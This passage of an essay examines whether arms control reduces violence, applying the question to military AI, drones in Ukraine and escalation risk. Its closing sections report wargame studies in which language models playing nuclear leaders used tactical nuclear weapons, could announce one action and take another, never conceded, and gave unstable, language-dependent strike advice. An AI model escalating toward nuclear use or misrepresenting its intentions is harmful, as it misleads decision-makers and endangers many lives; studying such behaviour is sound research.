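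A country that is behind might accept limits if it got something in return. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which states that regulated advanced AI would share its benefits and restrict chip exports to states that stayed outside. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise offered its members help with civilian nuclear power. In the model, such benefits raise R, the payoff from mutual restraint. If R rises from 3 to 3.5 and cheating is detected after one period, the minimum δ needed to sustain the agreement falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, warn that such clubs may entrench the division between rich and poor states, as critics say the nuclear treaty did.

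### What Washington and Beijing have said

The clearest statement on military AI came from Bessent after the Shenzhen summit. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. That wording would presumably allow a drone to choose and destroy a single truck by itself. Both versions cover more than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but they come from one official's account on television.

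The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

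The two governments have offered each other nothing on the pace of development. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, but Bessent insisted that the understanding would not affect competition between the two countries and that American companies had to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

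China objects to such restrictions and to calls for a slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In November China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should not put up technological barriers and that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported.

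Chinese advisers repeated the objection in early December at a Hong Kong forum described in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount" and would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This leaves some room for agreement, because Amodei's latest proposals include a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. But Gao was not speaking for the government, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

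The White House had said the new US-China dialogue on AI would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting about the dialogue in Shenzhen.

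## Whether arms control reduces violence

A government that accepts an arms limit gives up weapons, secrecy or freedom of action and expects to be safer in return. The argument for applying arms control to AI assumes that nuclear limits made people safer. This is hard to test, because no two countries have ever used nuclear weapons against each other, with or without treaties.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a treaty lowers the yearly chance of a nuclear war from 0.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and that such a war would kill 100 million people. The treaty would save about 100,000 lives a year on average, but it would raise the chance of 50 years without a nuclear war only from 78 per cent (0.995^50) to 82 per cent (0.996^50). Going 50 years without a nuclear war would therefore be very little evidence that the treaty had worked, and other evidence would be needed.

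### How limits could reduce violence

Schelling argued that arms limits can remove the temptation to strike first. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) reports two objections. Some scholars doubt that anyone can sort weapons into those that make a crisis more dangerous and those that make it safer. Others think nuclear weapons have made war between great powers so plainly suicidal that the exact make-up of each side's forces hardly matters.

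Limits could also leave fewer weapons to use if war breaks out anyway. For nuclear weapons, this matters little until the numbers are very low. Liang and Kimball recall that Senator Lamar Alexander, who voted for New START, said it left the United States with enough warheads "to blow any attacker to Kingdom Come". A war fought with 1,550 warheads on each side would ruin both countries about as surely as one fought with 6,000, although the smaller war would probably do less harm to countries downwind.

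Agreed limits with inspections make worst-case planning less necessary. If a government knows from inspections and declarations that its rival has between 1,500 and 1,600 warheads, it can plan for 1,600. Without them, it might think the rival could have anywhere from 1,400 to 2,200 and plan for 2,200. The rival then sees the extra weapons and does the same. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2010 that having neither limits on Russia nor insight into its forces would be "the worst of both possible worlds". In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) expected that American submarines might go to sea with more warheads and that Russia would not know how many.

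A treaty can also stigmatize a weapon, so that leaders stop considering it and officers stop training with it. The stigma could affect even governments that never signed. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty but used almost no antipersonnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that the latest survey of mine use lists the United States as a possible user, so the stigma may be fading.

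Arms limits that ease fear do little to stop a government set on war. Maurer points out that people who worry most about such governments want arms control to keep the peaceful side ahead, but an aggressive government has little reason to sign a treaty designed to hold it back.

### Fewer nuclear weapons

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today. Liang and Kimball credit the American and Russian reductions to a series of agreements between the two countries. The agreements required real cuts in missiles and launchers, but the American record suggests that they explain only part of the fall in warheads.

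According to declassified figures, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to about 23,000 by 1986, before any treaty required a reduction. It fell from about 19,000 in 1991 to 13,700 in 1992, before START I entered into force. Much of that drop followed George H. W. Bush's withdrawal of short-range weapons, which no treaty required. The stockpile halved between 2003 and 2009, although the Moscow Treaty limited only deployed warheads and did not require either side to destroy any.

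Treaties may have made it easier for governments to cut their nuclear arsenals, because a government that can count its rival's deployed missiles needs fewer spares of its own. But the end of the Cold War would probably have produced large cuts even without treaties.

### Poison gas and landmines

Armies have used gas and mines often enough for people to count the victims, so the effect of banning them is easier to study.

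Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million. Iraq killed thousands with it in the 1980s, including up to 5,000 in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. Since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, only Syria has killed people with chemical weapons on a comparable scale. The American government estimated that a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 killed 1,429 people, though other estimates were much lower. Syria then joined the convention under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept some, and in April 2017 its air force killed about 90 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

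*Our WMD treaties are working*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues in its abstract that these treaties have curbed both the spread and the use of such weapons. There is strong evidence that the Chemical Weapons Convention has reduced stocks. Its members have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents in front of inspectors, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023. The evidence that the convention has reduced use is weaker, because few armies used gas between 1918 and 1997, when it took effect. Gas also has limited value against soldiers with masks, so many of the armies that gave it up did not much want it.

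Syria also shows the problem of substitution. Chemical weapons killed perhaps 2,000 people in a war that killed several hundred thousand, most of them with bombs, shells and bullets. If Syria had fully obeyed a ban on chemical weapons, those 2,000 people would have survived only if the government had not killed them in another way.

The record on mines is mixed. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has recorded casualties since 1999, when the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 entered into force. Yearly casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, then rose sharply with the wars in Syria and Yemen. They were down to about 4,700 in 2022 but reached 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

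Half of the casualties in 2025 were in two countries outside the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. The count also includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover. In 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, about a quarter of that year's total, while improvised mines caused 2,077, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states, make many of the improvised mines.

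The withdrawals by Poland, Finland and the Baltic states cannot have caused the rise in 2025, because the first of them took effect only that December, but they may matter later. The National reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Poland's purchase alone would equal more than a quarter of the about 55 million stored mines that treaty members have destroyed. Ukraine is still a member, but it has tried to suspend the treaty during the war and has produced and used mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped from drones.

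### Arms races and war

If arms control works by preventing arms races, it matters whether arms races lead to war. Researchers have tested this by listing military disputes between states, noting which followed an arms race, and counting how many became wars. In 1979, Michael Wallace found that disputes were far more likely to become wars if they followed an arms race. Critics objected that he had not published his measure of an arms race and that he had split the two world wars into many separate cases. Paul Diehl corrected for these problems in 1983 and found no clear relationship. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tried several measures and sets of disputes and found a positive relationship much smaller than Wallace's. The table gives one of her tests.

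| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races caused the whole difference in Sample's test, preventing all 53 of them would have left about four wars (53 × 0.083) instead of 14. But governments also buy weapons because they expect a war, so some of those wars would have happened anyway. The figures give more support to the view that arms races are dangerous than to the maxim that preparing for war secures peace. They do not show that a treaty can stop an arms race between governments that expect to fight.

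Few studies directly test the effects of arms control treaties. *Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis on the period from 1816 to 1987, found that military spending stayed lower for about three years after a treaty and then rose again. Treaties that limited weapons also tended to come in calm periods and to be followed by calm ones, so the calm may have led to the treaties rather than resulted from them. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements made since the First World War and notes that few researchers have tried to establish whether such agreements succeeded.

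### Would they have done it anyway?

Most governments keep most of their treaties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this may be because most treaties require little of them. They proposed judging a treaty by how far governments depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that required much more would give its members more reason to cheat, and so would need stronger enforcement.

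A useless treaty can look effective if the countries that sign it were already less likely to fight. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals. Fifty are fairly friendly, with a 2 per cent chance of war over some period, and 50 are hostile, with a 20 per cent chance. Forty of the friendly pairs sign a treaty, but only five of the hostile ones do, and the treaty has no effect. The expected number of wars among the 45 pairs that signed is 40 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8, or 4 per cent of those pairs. Among the other 55 it is 10 × 0.02 + 45 × 0.2 = 9.2, or about 17 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that the treaty had cut the risk of war by three quarters.

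*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, examines whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no clear link. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that they found a 6.65 per cent chance that a country outside the treaty was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

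The comparison works only if the researchers have measured everything that affects both joining the treaty and wanting a bomb. They cannot have, because a government that wants a bomb may hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. CSIS considers theirs the best statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. The study also concerns the spread of nuclear weapons, and only indirectly the violence that more nuclear powers might cause.

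Evidence from single countries can help by sometimes showing what a government would have done without a treaty. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012, and now that it has left, it plans to make a million more. The treaty evidently changed what Finland stockpiled. Herzog argues in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (2025) that giving up nuclear weapons is a sacrifice for every state, because none can foresee what threats it will face. So even a government with no plans for a weapon loses an option when it signs a treaty.

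Selection can also hide a real effect. Governments negotiate limits with the rivals they fear most, while countries on good terms, such as Norway and Portugal, have little reason to. Simply comparing rivals that have treaties with friendly countries that don't could therefore make treaties look dangerous, much as comparing the death rates of patients and healthy people makes hospitals look dangerous.

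### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray went further than Downs and his colleagues in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He argued that governments need arms control only if they might fight each other, but the hostility that creates the need also prevents a useful agreement. Once relations are good enough for an agreement, the governments no longer need one. On this view, the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are to be expected, because the five countries gave up mines when an invasion seemed unlikely and wanted them back once it seemed possible.

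Gray's argument is weaker when governments are hostile enough to fear a war but still want to avoid one, the situation Schelling described. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. An informal pause in testing had collapsed in 1961 after three years, but all three kept to the treaty through the rest of the Cold War. It spared people the fallout from further atmospheric tests by the three, whether or not it prevented a war. But they could still test underground, so Gray could reply that they agreed because they gave up little.

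An agreement made when relations are good can also hold after they worsen. New START was signed in 2010, when relations between the United States and Russia were fairly good. Russia still appears to have stayed at or near the treaty's limits after 2022, when the two countries could hardly have negotiated a new one. Gray is right that arms control rarely begins in the worst periods, but this supports negotiating earlier more than it supports the claim that agreements achieve nothing.

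### The invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, while New START was in force. The treaty limited long-range nuclear weapons, and Russia attacked with tanks, missiles and infantry, so the invasion does not mean the treaty failed at its own task. The absence of a direct war between Russia and the United States is not evidence that the treaty succeeded either, because fear of nuclear retaliation would explain that without a treaty.

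The invasion of Ukraine shows that controlling the most destructive weapons doesn't necessarily prevent a very destructive war. Some theorists expect a stable nuclear balance to make smaller wars more likely, because an attacker can be more confident that nobody will escalate. If they are right, a treaty that made the balance more stable might have made the invasion more likely. But New START can't have added much to Russia's confidence, because Russia could have retaliated against the United States with or without the treaty.

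A different agreement, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, covered the weapons Russia used. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and both Russia and Ukraine belonged to it. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, seven years before it seized Crimea, and withdrew in 2023. This example supports Gray better than New START does, because Russia dropped the limits that might have obstructed its wars and kept to limits that did not.

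### Which drone deaths could a limit prevent?

Small drones now cause most casualties at the front in Ukraine. A Latvian intelligence report attributed 70 to 80 per cent of the killed and wounded on both sides to them, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). The Kyiv Independent gives about 80 per cent. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, claimed that drones killed or wounded 156,735 Russian soldiers between December 2025 and April 2026, or about 31,000 a month. He has an interest in a high number, but the independent estimates of the share are similar.

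Nobody has published a reliable count of how many of these attacks involved autonomy. Pilots steer most small attack drones by video. Some drones can follow a target on their own for the last few hundred metres after the pilot has chosen it, but most definitions would not count them as autonomous weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* describes AI integration as still to come.

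The number of casualties a limit on autonomy could prevent is roughly

N × d × a × (1 − s)

The limit prevents N × d × a × (1 − s) casualties, where N is the total number of casualties, d is the share caused by drones, a is the share of drone casualties that required autonomy, and s is the share of those that other weapons would have caused anyway. If N is 100,000, d is 75 per cent, a is 5 per cent and s is 80 per cent, the limit prevents 750 casualties. If armies come to rely on autonomy for half of their drone attacks, a rises to 50 per cent and the limit prevents 7,500. Only d comes from evidence; a and s are guesses.

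An army without drones would probably do much of the same killing with other weapons. Early in the war in Ukraine, artillery caused most of the casualties, as drones do now. Limiting autonomy could make a larger difference if autonomy makes each drone much more effective. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a thousand drones would hit 150 targets without the technology and 750 with it. An army that gave it up could hit as many targets with five times as many drones, but it would need the pilots to fly them. A limit on autonomy would therefore save the most soldiers' lives where pilots are scarce or jamming is heavy.

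### Does precision save civilians?

Opponents of limits argue that AI could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. An artillery shell may land a hundred metres from its target, while a drone with a much smaller charge can hit one vehicle. Euromaidan Press says small drones cause up to 90 per cent of Russian casualties and credits them with "unrivalled precision". When an army has to attack a gun beside a block of flats, the people inside are much safer if it uses such a drone instead of artillery.

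Yet civilian casualties have risen as armies have used more drones. In the first half of 2026 the United Nations recorded 1,396 civilians killed and 7,978 injured in Ukraine, 37 per cent more than a year before, according to Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks*. Short-range drones killed 418 and injured 2,437, about 30 per cent of the total. The Ukrainian news agency UNN cites a Conflict Intelligence Team count for 2025 in which drones of all kinds caused more civilian casualties than all other weapons together. That share is higher partly because the count includes the long-range drones that Russia sends against cities.

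Many of these attacks were deliberate. The same UNN report describes Russian operators around Kherson hunting civilians with small drones, a practice people there call a "human safari". A precise weapon makes it easier for an operator to kill a civilian on purpose.

Precision can also increase harm by making attacks cheap enough to repeat. If an army carries out 1,000 attacks a month and each causes an average of 0.2 civilian casualties, the monthly total is 200. If better weapons halve the casualties per attack but the army now carries out 3,000 attacks a month, the total rises to 300.

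None of this shows that AI itself makes attacks less discriminate. People steered most of the drones, and nobody knows how many civilians the same armies would have hit with artillery. A fair test would compare civilian casualties per military target destroyed in attacks with and without AI in similar places.

The place matters because a weapon can hit its chosen target even when that target is the wrong one. Suppose a program recognises 95 per cent of soldiers and mistakes 5 per cent of civilians for soldiers. Around a trench with 98 soldiers and two civilians, it would mark about 93 soldiers as targets and almost never a civilian. In a town with 50 soldiers and 950 civilians, it would mark 47 or 48 of each. An army could truthfully report excellent results from the trench and still kill as many civilians as soldiers in the town.

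### Escalation

AI might also make a war more likely, or turn a small one into a large one. Even a slight increase in the risk of nuclear war could matter more than any effect on the battlefield. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. But an AI model could influence the advice those humans receive.

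Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
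|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents. The game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

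Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a simpler method. They asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 written scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

The two results differ less than they appear to, because each player in Payne's games made about 16 choices. At 2 per cent a turn, the chance of using a nuclear weapon at least once would be 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28 per cent, which is still far below what Payne found. A long contest against an opponent who is also escalating probably leads to behaviour that single questions do not.

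The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to a model five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models an identical crisis up to the final decision and changed only the language, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A model whose advice changes for such reasons is dangerous even if it is cautious on average.

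Like the earlier role-plays, these studies are weak evidence about a real crisis. Payne's rules produced a winner every time, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) included them, and Payne reports that its models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Users may be able to reduce the problem, since *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found much less escalation after repeating an earlier wargame with two simple, non-technical changes.

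None of these experiments tested speed, because the models took turns and the game did not advance until they had moved. The worry about speed is that two automated systems could respond to each other several times before any person understood what had started. Something like this happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales and prices fell by about 9 per cent and then largely recovered, mostly within half an hour. An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange helped to stop the fall, but rival armies have no shared institution that could pause both sides' systems.
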